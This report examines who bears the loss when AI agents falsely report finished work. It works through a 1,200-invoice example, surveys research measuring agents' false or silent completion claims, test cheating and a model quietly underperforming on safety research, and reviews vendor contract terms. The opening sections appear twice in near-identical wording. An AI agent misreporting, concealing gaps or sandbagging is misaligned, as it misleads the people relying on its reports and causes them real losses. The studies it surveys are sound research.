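# Who Bears the Loss When an AI Agent's Completed Work Later Proves False

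## False completion, the parties and the losses

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out multi-step tasks largely by itself. It opens files, searches databases, runs code or makes payments, choosing each step based on the one before. Businesses use agents for programming, customer service, bookkeeping and other office work. When an agent stops, it usually writes a completion report, a final statement of what it did and whether the task is finished. The transcript is the stored record of the agent's messages, its tool calls and their results. It can be very long, and a buyer who had to read all of it would save little by using an agent, so people tend to rely on the report.

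Sometimes the agent's report is false, and the buyer learns this only after approving the work, paying for it and acting on it. By then somebody has lost money. The loss may fall on the company that trained the model, the company that sold the agent, the business that used it or the person who relied on the result, depending on contracts, the underlying law, the method and timing of payment, and insurance. Who bears the loss also affects how developers train agents, since a company that never pays for false reports has less reason to prevent them.

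### What counts as false completion

False completion is an agent's report that it has done work when its own record, or the result, shows that it has not. Researchers use both kinds of evidence. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) compare the report with the transcript. They asked agents to review folders of files and looked for claims that the transcript contradicts, such as having read a file the agent never opened. This check requires no guess about intent and applies whether or not the delivered work is right. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) compares the report with the state of the system afterwards. For example, an airline's agent tells a customer that a 686-dollar refund has gone through, but the airline's database holds no such refund.

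These checks can conflict. An agent that skips a hundred files may still write a correct summary by luck, and only the transcript will show that it skipped them. The check on results also catches some agents that did the work badly but reported it in good faith. Advani labels a customer-service run a false success when the system ends in the wrong state and the closing message uses wording such as "successfully" without admitting failure. An agent that issued the wrong refund and reported success would get the same label as one that reported success without issuing any refund. A buyer who wants to show that the work was never done, rather than done badly, will often need the transcript as well.

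When an agent reports that it cannot make a change, or hands the customer to a human, the buyer knows the job is unfinished and can hire someone else or withhold payment. The work behind an honest report can still be worse than the work behind a false one. In tests by Smyth and colleagues, agents that admitted to an incomplete review missed 76.8% of the defects the researchers had planted in the files, while agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2%. The admissions were still safer to receive, because nobody reading them would assume the files were clean.

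An agent's truthful report of work that turns out to be poor is not false completion either. *FinBalance* (Tumpati, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) gave six language models bundles of invoices, bank statements and contracts, and asked for bookkeeping entries and a balance sheet. One model, DeepSeek Chat, got the balance sheet right 6.7% of the time, but when the researchers' ledger program added up the model's entries, the result was right 47.3% of the time. A buyer may well have a complaint about the model's bad arithmetic, but the model had produced the entries and the balance sheet it was asked for.

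Some agents in the file-review tests delivered a review that looked finished and did not mention the files they had left unopened. Smyth and colleagues count this silence as misleading, as they do explicit false claims, and the two together made up 80.4% of the incomplete reviews. Someone who ordered a review of every file will take the silence to mean that every file was reviewed, but in a later dispute they will have no false statement to quote.

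### An example: 1,200 invoices

An accounting firm pays a vendor $200 a month for a bookkeeping agent, which runs on a separate developer's model. The firm has the agent reconcile a client's 1,200 invoices, matching each one against orders and payments so that the client pays every bill once. The agent reports that it reconciled all 1,200, but its transcript shows that it opened only 900. The firm passes the books on to the client, who relies on them. Sixty days after the agent's report, the client finds $40,000 in duplicate payments that it cannot recover. Redoing the work costs another $3,000.

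The case is invented, but the share of invoices the agent opened, 75%, is plausible. When Smyth and colleagues barred Claude Sonnet 5 from delegating to helper agents, it opened 72% of the files on average.

The agent could have reported honestly that it had reconciled 900 invoices and had not opened the other 300. Some invoices should be reported as not reconciled even after careful work, because the documents contradict each other. A firm that buys bookkeeping is paying partly for these warnings. Tumpati and colleagues built 230 of their 710 test cases with mismatched invoice totals or conflicting bank balances, and the right answer in those cases is to flag the contradiction and not produce a balance sheet.

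The example assumes that the duplicates were among the 300 unopened invoices. Even then, opening them might not have prevented the loss. In the file-review tests, agents reported a planted defect 83.2% of the time when they had read all the evidence for it, and 1.8% of the time when they had not. Invoices may be easier or harder to review than those files, but the gap is wide enough that the skipped work probably caused the loss. A defendant could still argue that it did not.

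### The four parties

*Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, a 2023 OpenAI white paper by Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues, gives an early description of the parties. It names a model developer, a system deployer that builds and runs the larger system around the model, and a user who gives the agent its goals. The deployer role is too broad for deciding who bears a loss, because it combines the company that sells an agent with the business that uses it, and the two are often unrelated and have opposed interests. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from IMDA, Singapore's regulator for information and media, lists them separately as providers of agent systems and deploying organisations. It also lists model developers, end users and suppliers of the tools through which agents reach outside systems.

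The four parties here follow that division:

- The developer trains the model on which the agent runs.
- The vendor sells the agent as a product or service.
- The deployer puts the agent to work in its own operations or for its customers. In the example this is the accounting firm.
- The user relies on the finished work. In the example this is the client.

"User" therefore has a different meaning than in the OpenAI paper, where it would refer to whoever at the accounting firm typed the instructions. The client may never have seen the agent and may not know the firm uses one.

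One company can hold several of these roles. A developer that sells its own bookkeeping agent is also the vendor. If the client drops the accounting firm and subscribes directly, the client becomes both deployer and user. A firm that builds an agent in-house on a model it buys from a developer is both vendor and deployer. Companies can also share a role. Shavit and colleagues describe a scheduling assistant for which OpenAI runs part of the system and an app company builds the rest.

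Companies that deal with each other usually do so under a contract. The invoice example has three contracts, between client and firm, firm and vendor, and vendor and developer. For any of the 40,000 dollar loss to pass to the developer by contract alone, a claim has to succeed under all three, and a single unfavourable clause can stop it. If the client had bought the agent directly from the developer, a claim under one contract would be enough.

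Every party could have done something to prevent the loss, which makes it harder to decide who should bear it. Shavit and colleagues imagine a user who tells an agent to buy supplies for a Japanese cheesecake. The agent buys a plane ticket to Japan, and the user notices too late for a refund. The developer could have made the model more reliable, the deployer could have required approval for purchases, and the user could have withheld the credit card, so "every party can arguably cast blame on the other". The same is true of the invoices. The developer could have trained the model to report its gaps. The vendor could have added a program that counts opened invoices and compares the count with the report. If the vendor gave it access to the transcript, the firm could have picked ten invoices at random and looked for them there, a check that would have missed the problem only about 6% of the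 time. The client could have looked for repeated payments sooner. Shavit and colleagues argue that at least one person or company should be accountable for every uncompensated direct harm, so that someone has a reason to prevent it. That seems right to me as a minimum, but it doesn't settle which person or company should be accountable.

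## False completion, the parties and the losses

An AI agent is a program, built on a language model, that carries out a task of many steps largely by itself. It opens files, searches databases, runs code or makes payments, and chooses each step based on the one before. Businesses use agents for programming, customer service, bookkeeping and other office work. When an agent stops, it usually writes a completion report, a final statement of what it did and whether the task is finished. The transcript is the stored record of the agent's messages, its tool calls and their results. It can be very long, and a buyer who had to read all of it would gain little by using an agent, so people tend to rely on the report.

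Sometimes an agent's report that it has completed the work is false, and the buyer learns this only after approving the work, paying for it and acting on it. By then somebody has lost money. The loss may fall on the company that trained the model, the company that sold the agent, the business that used it or the person who relied on the result. Who bears it depends on contracts, the law behind them, the method and timing of payment, and insurance. This can also affect how developers train agents, since a company that never pays for false reports has less reason to prevent them.

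### What counts as false completion

False completion is an agent's report that it has done work when its own record, or the result, shows that it has not. The definition includes both checks because researchers use both. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, compare the report with the transcript. They asked agents to review folders of files and looked for claims that the transcript contradicts, such as having read a file the agent never opened. Their check requires no guess about intent and does not depend on whether the delivered work is right. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, compares the report with the state of the system afterwards. For example, an airline's agent tells a customer that a refund of 686 dollars has gone through, but the airline's database holds no such refund.

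These checks can conflict. An agent that skips a hundred files may still write a correct summary by luck, and only the transcript will show that it skipped them. The check on results also catches some agents that did the work badly but reported it in good faith. Advani labels a customer-service run a false success when the system ends in the wrong state and the closing message contains wording such as "successfully", with no admission of failure. An agent that issued the wrong refund and one that issued none would get the same label if both reported success. A buyer who wants to show that the work was never done, rather than done badly, will often need the transcript as well.

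When an agent instead reports failure openly, by writing that it cannot make a change or by handing the customer to a human, the buyer knows the job is unfinished and can hire someone else or hold back payment. The work behind an honest report can still be worse than the work behind a false one. In the tests by Smyth and colleagues, agents that admitted to an incomplete review missed 76.8% of the defects the researchers had planted in the files, while agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2%. The admissions were still safer to receive, because nobody reading them would assume the files were clean.

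An agent that truthfully reports work that turns out to be poor has also not committed false completion. *FinBalance* (Tumpati, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) gave six language models bundles of invoices, bank statements and contracts, and asked for bookkeeping entries and a balance sheet. When the researchers' ledger program added up the entries from one model, DeepSeek Chat, the balance sheet was right 47.3% of the time, while the model's own balance sheet was right 6.7% of the time. A buyer may well have a complaint about the model's bad arithmetic, but bad arithmetic is not a false claim to have done the work.

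Some agents in the file-review tests delivered a finished-looking review without mentioning the files they had left unopened. Smyth and colleagues count this silence as misleading, along with explicit false claims, and the two together made up 80.4% of the incomplete reviews. Someone who ordered a review of every file will take the silence to mean that every file was reviewed, but will have no false statement to quote in a later dispute.

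### An example: 1,200 invoices

An accounting firm pays a vendor 200 dollars a month for a bookkeeping agent, which runs on a model from a separate developer. The firm has the agent reconcile a client's 1,200 invoices, which means matching each one against orders and payments so that the client pays every bill only once. The agent reports that it reconciled all 1,200, but its transcript shows that it opened only 900. The firm passes the books on to the client, who relies on them. Sixty days after the agent's report, the client finds 40,000 dollars of duplicate payments that it cannot recover. Redoing the work costs another 3,000 dollars.

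The case is hypothetical, but it is plausible that an agent would open only 75% of the invoices. Claude Sonnet 5 opened an average of 72% of the files when Smyth and colleagues barred it from delegating to helper agents.

The agent could have honestly reported that it had reconciled 900 invoices and had not opened the other 300. Even after careful work, "not reconciled" is the correct outcome for some invoices because the documents contradict each other, and a firm that buys bookkeeping is partly buying warnings about such problems. Tumpati and colleagues built 230 of their 710 test cases with mismatched invoice totals or conflicting bank balances. The right answer in those cases is to flag the contradiction and produce no balance sheet.

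The example assumes that the duplicates were among the 300 unopened invoices. Even then, opening them might not have prevented the loss. In the file-review tests, agents reported a planted defect 83.2% of the time when they had read all the evidence for it, and 1.8% of the time when they had not. Invoices may be easier or harder to review than those files, but the gap is wide enough that the skipped work probably caused the loss. A defendant could still dispute causation, because the tests make it only probable.

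### The four parties

In an early description of the parties, the OpenAI white paper *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems* (Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) names a model developer, a system deployer that builds and runs the larger system around the model, and a user who gives the agent its goals. The deployer role is too broad for deciding who bears a loss, because the company that sells an agent and the business that uses it often have opposed interests. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's information and media regulator, IMDA, separates the two. It lists model developers, providers of agent systems, the deploying organisation, end users, and suppliers of the tools through which agents reach outside systems.

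A similar division works for losses:

- The developer trains the model on which the agent runs.
- The vendor sells the agent as a product or service.
- The deployer puts the agent to work in its own operations or for its customers. In the example this is the accounting firm.
- The user relies on the finished work. In the example this is the client.

"User" therefore means something different here than in the OpenAI paper, where it would mean whoever at the accounting firm typed the instructions. The client may never have seen the agent and may not know that the firm uses one.

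One company can hold several of these roles. A developer that sells its own bookkeeping agent is also the vendor. A client that drops the accounting firm and subscribes directly becomes both deployer and user. A firm that builds an agent in-house on a model bought from another company does the vendor's job as well as the deployer's. Companies can also share a role. Shavit and colleagues describe a scheduling assistant for which OpenAI runs part of the system and an app company builds the rest.

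Each company in the chain usually has a contract with the next. The invoice example has three contracts, between client and firm, firm and vendor, and vendor and developer. For any of the 40,000 dollar loss to reach the developer by contract alone, a claim has to succeed under all three, and a single unfavourable clause can stop it. If the client had bought the agent directly from the developer, a claim would have to succeed under only one.

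Assigning the loss is harder because every party could have done something to prevent or limit it. Shavit and colleagues imagine an agent that is told to buy supplies for a Japanese cheesecake and instead buys a plane ticket to Japan, which its user notices too late for a refund. The developer could have made the model more reliable, the system deployer could have required approval for purchases, and the user could have refused to let the agent buy anything. They write that "every party can arguably cast blame on the other". The same is true in the invoice case. The developer could have trained the model to report its gaps. The vendor could have added a program that counts opened invoices and compares the count with the report. If the vendor gave it access, the firm could have picked ten invoices at random and looked for them in the transcript, which would have missed the problem only about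 6% of the time. The client could have looked for repeated payments sooner. Shavit and colleagues argue that at least one person or company should be accountable for every uncompensated direct harm, so that someone has a reason to prevent it. That is a sensible minimum, but it doesn't settle which party should be accountable.

### What there is to lose

The fee is the smallest part of the firm's loss. The firm paid 200 dollars for the month, and by day 60 it has probably paid for a second. A refund in proportion to the skipped invoices would be 50 dollars. Redoing the work costs 3,000 dollars, or fifteen monthly fees. The duplicate payments are a consequential loss, meaning harm that follows from relying on bad work, beyond the fee and the cost of redoing it. They total 40,000 dollars, more than the firm would pay the vendor in sixteen years.

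Harm can also reach third parties. A bank may have relied on the same books when it lent to the client, or a buyer may have used them to price the business. Neither is a party to any of the three contracts. The example doesn't include a figure for this harm, but in a real case it could exceed all the other losses combined.

*Quantifying Trust* (Hua, Peng and colleagues, 2026), which proposes a payment standard for agents, also stresses that the possible loss can far exceed the price. A small coding error can take a service offline, and a wrong tax filing can bring penalties and audits. The paper then sorts tasks by whether the agent controls the user's money before anyone can check the outcome. A tax-filing agent, unlike a trading agent, doesn't control that money, so the paper treats the user's exposure as limited to the fee. That is hard to reconcile with the penalties and audits it had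 just listed. The sorting captures only money at risk before delivery. The bookkeeping agent never touches the client's bank account either, but people believed its report after delivery, and the resulting loss was 200 times its monthly fee.

### From report to discovery

The loss builds up over a sequence of events. The agent reports that the work is done, the buyer accepts it, pays and relies on it, and finally someone discovers that the report was false. Acceptance is the point at which the contract or the law treats the buyer as having approved the work, whether by a statement, by using it or by staying silent. The order can vary. Hua and colleagues observe that users of agents mostly pay up front, and monthly subscriptions often work that way. The firm and the client may also accept at different times, the firm when it takes the agent's books and the client when it takes the firm's.

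False completion tends to lengthen the last stretch. A crash or a refusal prompts someone to look, but a confident report makes checking seem unnecessary. IMDA warns of automation bias, the tendency to over-trust an automated system, especially if it has worked well before. It also describes errors passing from one agent to the next, for example when an invented stock figure leads other agents to order the wrong quantities. In the invoice case, the client keeps paying from the same books, and next month's reconciliation starts from this month's wrong balances.

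Data on employee fraud give a rough sense of how much late detection can cost. In ACFE's *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026), a study of 2,402 cases by the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners, frauds caught within six months had a median loss of 40,000 dollars. The median was 100,000 dollars for frauds lasting seven to twelve months and 1.115 million for those lasting more than five years. These figures probably overstate the effect of delay for agents, because a thief keeps stealing until someone notices, while a single false report does harm only as long as people act on it. Seniority also affects the losses. Schemes by owners and executives ran for a median of 23 months, against 8 for ordinary employees, and took more than three times as much per month. Delay therefore does not explain all of the increase, though it probably explains some.

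Remedies shrink over the same weeks. Before acceptance the firm can reject the work, and before payment it can keep its money. Afterwards it has to ask for the money back and prove why it is owed. Once the client has relied on the books, the cash is with suppliers who may have spent it or gone out of business. The vendor may have deleted the transcript, and a contractual deadline for complaints may have passed. The outcome can then depend heavily on whether the fault was a latent defect, one that reasonable inspection at acceptance would not have found. The 300 unopened invoices are easy to find with the transcript but very hard to find from the report alone.

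### Ways to move the loss

Contracts can assign the loss in advance. A vendor can promise to compensate the firm for certain failures, or it can limit the total it could owe with a liability cap. These terms do not bind consumers or regulators. By the same logic, a cap agreed between vendor and firm does not in itself limit what the client can claim from the firm. The US law firm Frankfurt Kurnit expects many of the first big disputes over agents to arise between businesses and their AI vendors, each trying to shift responsibility to the other.

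The law can impose duties that no contract mentions. Frankfurt Kurnit points to agency law, product liability and negligence, and considers it unsettled in the United States who is responsible. Since January 1, 2026, California's statute AB 316 has barred anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The statute leaves all four parties open to claims but does not settle which of them is liable.

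Payment terms can delay when the vendor is paid. Under escrow, a third party holds the fee and releases it only when stated conditions are met, so the vendor isn't paid until someone has checked the work. Other terms let the buyer hold back part of the price for a period after acceptance or give the buyer a right to reclaim it. In the example, these arrangements apply only to the fee of 200 dollars a month. They could affect the 40,000 dollars only if they led someone to find the gap early or if the vendor had put up a larger sum as security.

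Insurance can cover the larger sum. Hua and colleagues note that building contractors post performance bonds and accountants carry liability insurance. They propose that underwriters do something similar for agents by assessing the risk, charging a premium and reimbursing the user when a covered failure occurs. The insurer, a company outside the original four parties, then bears the loss up to the policy's limit. Because it recovers its costs through premiums, it has its own reasons to find out how often an agent's reports are true.

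## How often agents report unfinished work as done, and what it costs

Published rates of false completion range from 0.1% to more than 80%, mostly because researchers calculate them differently. Some count any wrong statement in a report, while others count only severe ones. Some divide by all of an agent's jobs, while others divide by only the jobs it failed. Nearly all of the evidence concerns software work.

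### Twelve models and five file reviews

The most detailed figures come from OverclaimBench, a set of file-review tests by Smyth and colleagues. They gave twelve models five jobs: auditing the security of a billing service, reviewing an infrastructure configuration, deciding whether a payments program was ready for release, checking a collection of mathematical proofs, and planning a software team's next round of work. Each job had 100 to 519 files.

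Eight proprietary models ran in their developers' coding tools, and four open-weight models, which anyone can download, ran in Anthropic's Claude Code. Every model did every job 20 times, except that Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three code reviews, which left 1,140 runs. The prompts asked each agent to describe the scope of its review and did not pressure it to claim success. The proprietary models could take in all of a job's files at once, so lack of space does not explain why they skipped some.

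A program measured coverage from the transcripts. It counted a file as opened if a tool result contained at least one line of text that appeared in none of the job's other files. This included files that a helper agent opened, but not files whose names only appeared in a list.

Each job also contained one to four planted defects, such as a billing service that kept full card numbers or a fraud alarm with its response switched off. Before the tests, the researchers recorded every line an agent would need to read to spot each defect. They checked that a model given only the relevant files reported the defect, and that it stopped reporting the defect once they had repaired it. The defects let the researchers tell whether an agent that skipped a file missed something the buyer needed to know.

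Agents left at least one file unopened in 774 runs, or 67.9%. Another language model, Claude Opus 4.8, compared what each of these agents delivered with the list of files it had not opened. It found 409 false claims of a full review, 213 reports that did not mention the gap, and 152 that admitted it. The first two groups make up the 80.4% of incomplete runs mentioned earlier, or 54.6% of all runs. The 54.6% figure is closer to a buyer's risk, because a buyer does not know in advance which jobs the agent will leave incomplete.

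The models differed widely. The last column of this table is a share of each model's incomplete runs, and the other columns are shares of all its runs.

| Model | Opened every file | Admitted the gap | Did not mention the gap | Falsely claimed a full review | Misleading, if incomplete |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 39% | 25% | 0% | 36% | 59.0% |
| GLM-5.3 | 40% | 21% | 8% | 31% | 65.0% |
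| GLM-5.3-Flash | 40% | 20% | 5% | 35% | 66.7% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 47% | 13% | 1% | 39% | 75.5% |
| Grok-4.6 | 18% | 20% | 54% | 8% | 75.6% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 43% | 10% | 5% | 42% | 82.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 25% | 13% | 14% | 48% | 82.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0% | 15% | 30% | 55% | 85.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 33% | 10% | 15% | 42% | 85.1% |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 18% | 8% | 46% | 28% | 90.2% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 41% | 3% | 22% | 34% | 94.9% |
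| GPT-5.6-luna | 22% | 3% | 31% | 44% | 96.2% |

When Claude Opus 5 left a gap in its work, it either admitted the gap or made a false claim about it, while Grok-4.6 mostly did not mention its gaps. Agents can also mislead with true statements. In one run, GPT-5.6-terra wrote truthfully that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules" of the payments program, but it had opened only 136 of them. In one proof review, Claude Sonnet 5 falsely reported that it had read all 240 proofs in full, when it had opened only one.

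Smyth and colleagues also ran six of the models another 1,200 times, either requiring or prohibiting helper agents. Requiring helpers cut the number of incomplete reviews from 342 to 195 out of 600, but the share of incomplete reviews that were misleading rose from 80.7% to 93.8%. The researchers conclude that helpers do not improve honesty. A buyer would still have received fewer misleading reports with helpers, because the share of all runs that produced one fell from 46% to about 31%. Within the Claude and GPT families, the researchers found no sign that more capable models were more likely to disclose incomplete work.

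Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed 58.2% of the planted defects, about 1.8 times the 32.4% missed by agents that had opened every file. Agents that did not mention a gap in their review missed 42.0%. These comparisons pool jobs of different difficulty, so the skipped files may not account for the whole difference. A vendor could also cite the 32.4% to argue that the buyer might have suffered part of the loss even if the agent had opened every file.

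A stricter coverage test would raise the 67.9% figure. An agent passed if it saw one unique line from each file, and 17.8% of the runs that passed had read less than half of the lines. Only 19.3% of all runs saw every unique line. One GPT-5.6-sol run read 57% of the lines in the proof review, reported that it had read all 240 files, and still counts as complete. But the test can undercount what agents learn by searching. If a search for a risky command returns nothing from a file, that file counts as unopened, although the agent has learned something about it. The effect of a stricter test on the 80.4% figure is harder to predict, since it would move both honest and misleading reports into the incomplete group.

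The model judge does not affect the 67.9%, because it only sorts runs that the program has already marked as incomplete. Smyth and colleagues had it judge each of those 774 runs eight times, and in 91.1% of them it gave the same verdict every time. When its verdicts differed, they were usually split between a false claim of a full review and a failure to mention the gap, both of which count as misleading. The misleading share averaged 81.1% across the repeated verdicts, almost the same as the published figure. The judge is therefore consistent, though repetition would not reveal a mistake that it makes every time.

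The choice of jobs probably affects the rates more than the choice of judge does. Simpler sets of files did not reliably produce the behaviour, so the researchers built demanding ones, mainly by testing them on Claude Opus. They warn against applying the rates to agents' work in general.

### Real coding sessions

Most evidence from ordinary use comes from SWE-chat, a public collection of conversations between programmers and coding agents. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) randomly sampled 500 of its sessions and took one work report from each where they could, for a total of 435. One researcher compared each report with the agent's records, and another verified the result. They found at least one unfaithful claim in 162 reports (37.24%), and two or more in 100 of those.

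The researchers call a claim unfaithful if the records contradict it or do not support it. This definition covers more than false reports of completion. An agent that finished the job but miscounted the files it had created would be counted in the 37.24%. The researchers left claims unresolved when the records were missing, so they may have overlooked some false ones. They present the figure as a description of their sample, not an estimate for all of SWE-chat.

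Yang and colleagues used a separate set of cases to study what kinds of claims go wrong. They started with 1,221 cases that *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) had labelled as inaccurate self-reporting, and kept those in which a user challenged a claim and the agent then admitted that it was wrong or unsupported. They were able to classify 339 claims, of which 69.3% overstated the success of the work. Multiplying this by the 37.24% would be a mistake, because the sample includes only claims that users disputed and agents then conceded.

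The overstatements mostly accompanied real work. In about a third of the 339 claims, the agent reported work as complete when a required part was missing. In another fifth, it promised behaviour that failed under some condition the task included. Only 3.8% misstated which actions the agent had taken, when it took them or what they changed. In one typical case, the agent merged the changes, passed 225 tests, uploaded the result to the wrong repository and reported "Done". The buyer would call that a false report, but the vendor would call it a defect in honest work. This report counts it as false completion because the agent had not delivered what was asked, but a contract that covers only invented work would not help the buyer.

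Yang and colleagues also found that resolving 286 of the admitted problems took an average of 4.3 more user messages and 12.71 minutes of recorded agent activity per problem. Half took 5.57 minutes or less, and a tenth took more than 32. These times exclude the user's reading, checking and typing between messages, so multiplying them by an hourly wage would not give the labour cost. They also include finishing the omitted work, some of which the agent would have needed to do anyway.

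The selection matters even more for estimating the time lost, because in every case in this group somebody noticed the problem, objected, and got the agent to concede. The 12.71-minute figure therefore covers only false reports that a user catches during the conversation, not cases like the invoice example, where nobody objects for sixty days.

Tang and colleagues studied a broader set of 20,574 coding sessions from SWE-chat and another public source. They used a language model to find 16,118 episodes in which a programmer corrected the agent or pushed back, and 22.58% of these, or about 3,640, involved inaccurate reporting. At most 18% of the sessions contained such an episode, since some may have contained several. The count excludes false reports that nobody disputed.

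Inaccurate reporting made up a growing share of the episodes between February 2025 and April 2026, while the overall rate of episodes per user message fell. The share may have grown because other problems declined faster, rather than because agents' reports became less accurate. In 90.5% of episodes of all kinds, the programmer lost only effort and trust, and 11 of the 16,118 caused damage that was hard to reverse. These outcomes depend on someone watching the agent, since it fixed the problem only after an objection in 91.49% of the cases where the logs record how the problem ended.

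Transluce's *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* reports a much lower rate. The research group found severe overselling in 1.8% of 4,788 SWE-chat sessions and 0.1% of 3,627 sessions from its own staff. It counted a false claim as severe if the claim had serious consequences, such as putting untested code into live use, or was flagrant, as when an agent reads a failed test and reports success. It did not count a wrong claim as severe if the agent had some basis for it and seemed to believe it.

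The 1.8% and 37.24% figures can both be right, because the first is the share of sessions with a severe case and the second is the share of reports with any unfaithful claim. The lower figure is probably closer to the rate of errors that lead to a legal claim, but it still includes some that cause little loss. In one severe case, for example, an agent invented a record of product decisions that its user had never made. The user noticed at once, and the agent withdrew the file.

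### Failed tasks and broken tools

Advani provides the best figures for work other than coding, from 9,876 simulated customer-service runs. When agents failed a task, they reported success in 45% of the airline cases and 48% of the retail cases, but in only 3% of the telecom cases. Agents succeeded at most tasks, though, so only 6.2% of all runs ended in false success. The share was about 10% for airline and retail work together and 0.4% for telecom.

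In the telecom tasks, the simulated customer could check the state of the system independently, while in the other two areas only the agent had access. Agents may make fewer false reports when the customer can check, or customers may catch the problem before the conversation ends. Advani treats this as a hypothesis because only one of the three areas gave customers access, and it produced just 15 false successes. If the hypothesis is correct, giving buyers a way to check results would prevent some losses that contracts could only shift between the parties.

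The rate again varied widely by model, with GPT-5.2 reporting success in 13% of its failures and Qwen3-Max-Thinking in 79%. Advani found a still higher average, 75.8% of failures, in a test where agents handled email, shopping and payments. That test used much older models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3, and left out runs where the agent never stated whether it had succeeded.

In *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave eleven models, all now superseded, 200 tasks made deliberately impossible by disabled tools, unhelpful files or documents that did not exist. In four of the five types of task, agents on average failed to report the problem 61% to 76% of the time. In the fifth, 54% of the time, they used a similar file instead of the one the user had named and did not say so. When the user asked for a document that did not exist online, agents fabricated one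 in 45% of cases without indicating that it was synthetic.

These rates are a poor guide to how often agents misreport ordinary work, because ordinary tools usually function. They are more useful for deciding who could have prevented a false report. When Guo and colleagues told three of the models not to guess and to report any problem, the rate of concealment fell from 64–83% to 25–50%. A deployer can therefore reduce the risk with clear instructions but probably cannot remove it. Concealment rose when the models had to answer in a fixed format, which businesses often require to make agents easier to connect to other software.

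### What developers and outside evaluators report

Developers now measure the problem themselves and publish some of the results in system cards, which describe a model's tests and known risks. According to Smyth and colleagues, Anthropic scores its Claude 5 models on "false completion claims" in their system cards. In the card for Opus 5, Anthropic also acknowledges that the model can pass on claims from helper agents without verifying them. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 lists "overclaiming success" among the misaligned behaviours it found in coding traffic. The two companies appear to measure different things, so buyers cannot easily compare their models using the cards. The cards could still matter in a dispute, because a developer that tests for false completion can hardly claim to be unaware of it.

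METR (2026), an independent evaluator, detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested in the same setup, though cheating on a test is different from misreporting finished work. METR's May 2026 *Frontier Risk Report* is more relevant to completion reports, as Smyth and colleagues cite it for cases in which agents fabricated accomplishments or presented them misleadingly. In November 2026, OpenAI reported that its GPT-6 Astra model had done weaker work on some safety research without saying so.

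### What the figures leave out

None of these studies measures how much money people lose through false completion. To cover the loss in the invoice example, a vendor would need to know how often such a loss occurs. The loss is 43,000 dollars, including the cost of redoing the work, and the fee is 200 dollars a month. If the agent does one such job a month, the fee covers the expected loss only if at most one job in 215 goes wrong this way.

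Transluce's two rates fall on either side of that line. At 1.8%, the expected loss would be 774 dollars a month, almost four times the fee, and at 0.1% it would be 43 dollars. Neither rate comes from bookkeeping, and most severe cases would probably cost far less than 43,000 dollars. But the vendor could be comfortably profitable or quickly insolvent depending on its actual rate, which it cannot look up.

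The studies also don't show how long people take to discover false reports. Conversation logs show researchers only what happens before the log ends, and for 90.67% of the episodes Tang and colleagues studied, they could not tell whether anyone had resolved the problem. Anyone setting a deadline for buyers' complaints would want to know how many false reports are discovered within a week, a month or a year. Yang and colleagues could find unfaithful claims that no user had noticed, but they do not report when, or whether, anyone would have found them.

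Rates for most office work are missing as well. Advani used simulated customers, and the bookkeeping tests by Tumpati and colleagues scored the books, not whether a completion report was true. Applying the coding figures to accounting would be risky, particularly for the time to discovery. A programmer can often run the program and see that it fails, as many of the users in SWE-chat did. The client in the invoice example has no equally quick way to test the books, so a false report could easily go unnoticed for longer.

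## How vendors' standard terms place the loss

A firm that pays $200 a month for a bookkeeping agent rarely negotiates the contract. It accepts the vendor's standard terms by clicking a button or by using the service. If a completion report later proves false, those terms largely determine how much the firm can recover, unless a court declines to enforce them.

The terms vary less than the products. OpenAI and Anthropic, AI developers that also sell agents, use much the same clauses as Sierra, which sells customer-service agents, and Cognition, which sells the programming agent Devin.

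### Responsibility for actions and the duty to check

Under the agent section of OpenAI's *Service terms* (updated November 13, 2026), users decide what access, authority and instructions to give OpenAI's agents, and are responsible for what the agents do and share on their behalf. This includes purchases, so a user who notices a wrong payment has to take it up with the bank or payment company. Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (effective October 8, 2025) likewise make the user responsible for all "Actions", which include operating software and processing data for the user.

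Some business software terms include a similar clause. Under the *AI Terms* of APS, a payroll company, anything its AI does at a user's request counts as an authorised action of the user's employer. An employer that never approved a particular payment would struggle to blame APS for it.

These clauses fit an agent's wrong actions better than its omissions. The bookkeeping agent's main failure was not opening 300 invoices, and the buyer's duty to check the work matters more for omissions like that. OpenAI requires oversight "appropriate to the task and its potential consequences", including review of the agent's actions and messages.

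Anthropic is stricter with businesses. Customers who accept its *Commercial Terms of Service* acknowledge that nobody should rely on factual assertions in the model's output without independently checking them, and they must pass this warning on to their own users. "All 1,200 invoices reconciled" is a factual assertion, so a vendor that builds a bookkeeping agent on Anthropic's model must warn the accounting firm not to rely on such a report unchecked. If the firm relies on it anyway and brings a claim, the vendor can cite the warning in its defense.

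A full independent check would cost about as much as redoing the work, far more than the fee. OpenAI's wording could allow a cheaper check, such as looking for ten random invoices in the transcript. But the firm would find out whether ten was enough only in a dispute after a loss.

### What the vendor promises about the work

The law often adds unwritten promises to a sale, for example that the product is of ordinary quality or fit for the buyer's purpose. All four companies disclaim those promises, as far as the law allows, by selling their services "as is". Anthropic disclaims any warranty that its services or outputs are accurate, complete or free of errors. Cognition's *Platform Terms of Service* (last updated April 3, 2025), which apply to customers who sign up through its website, disclaim any warranty that Devin will "achieve any intended result".

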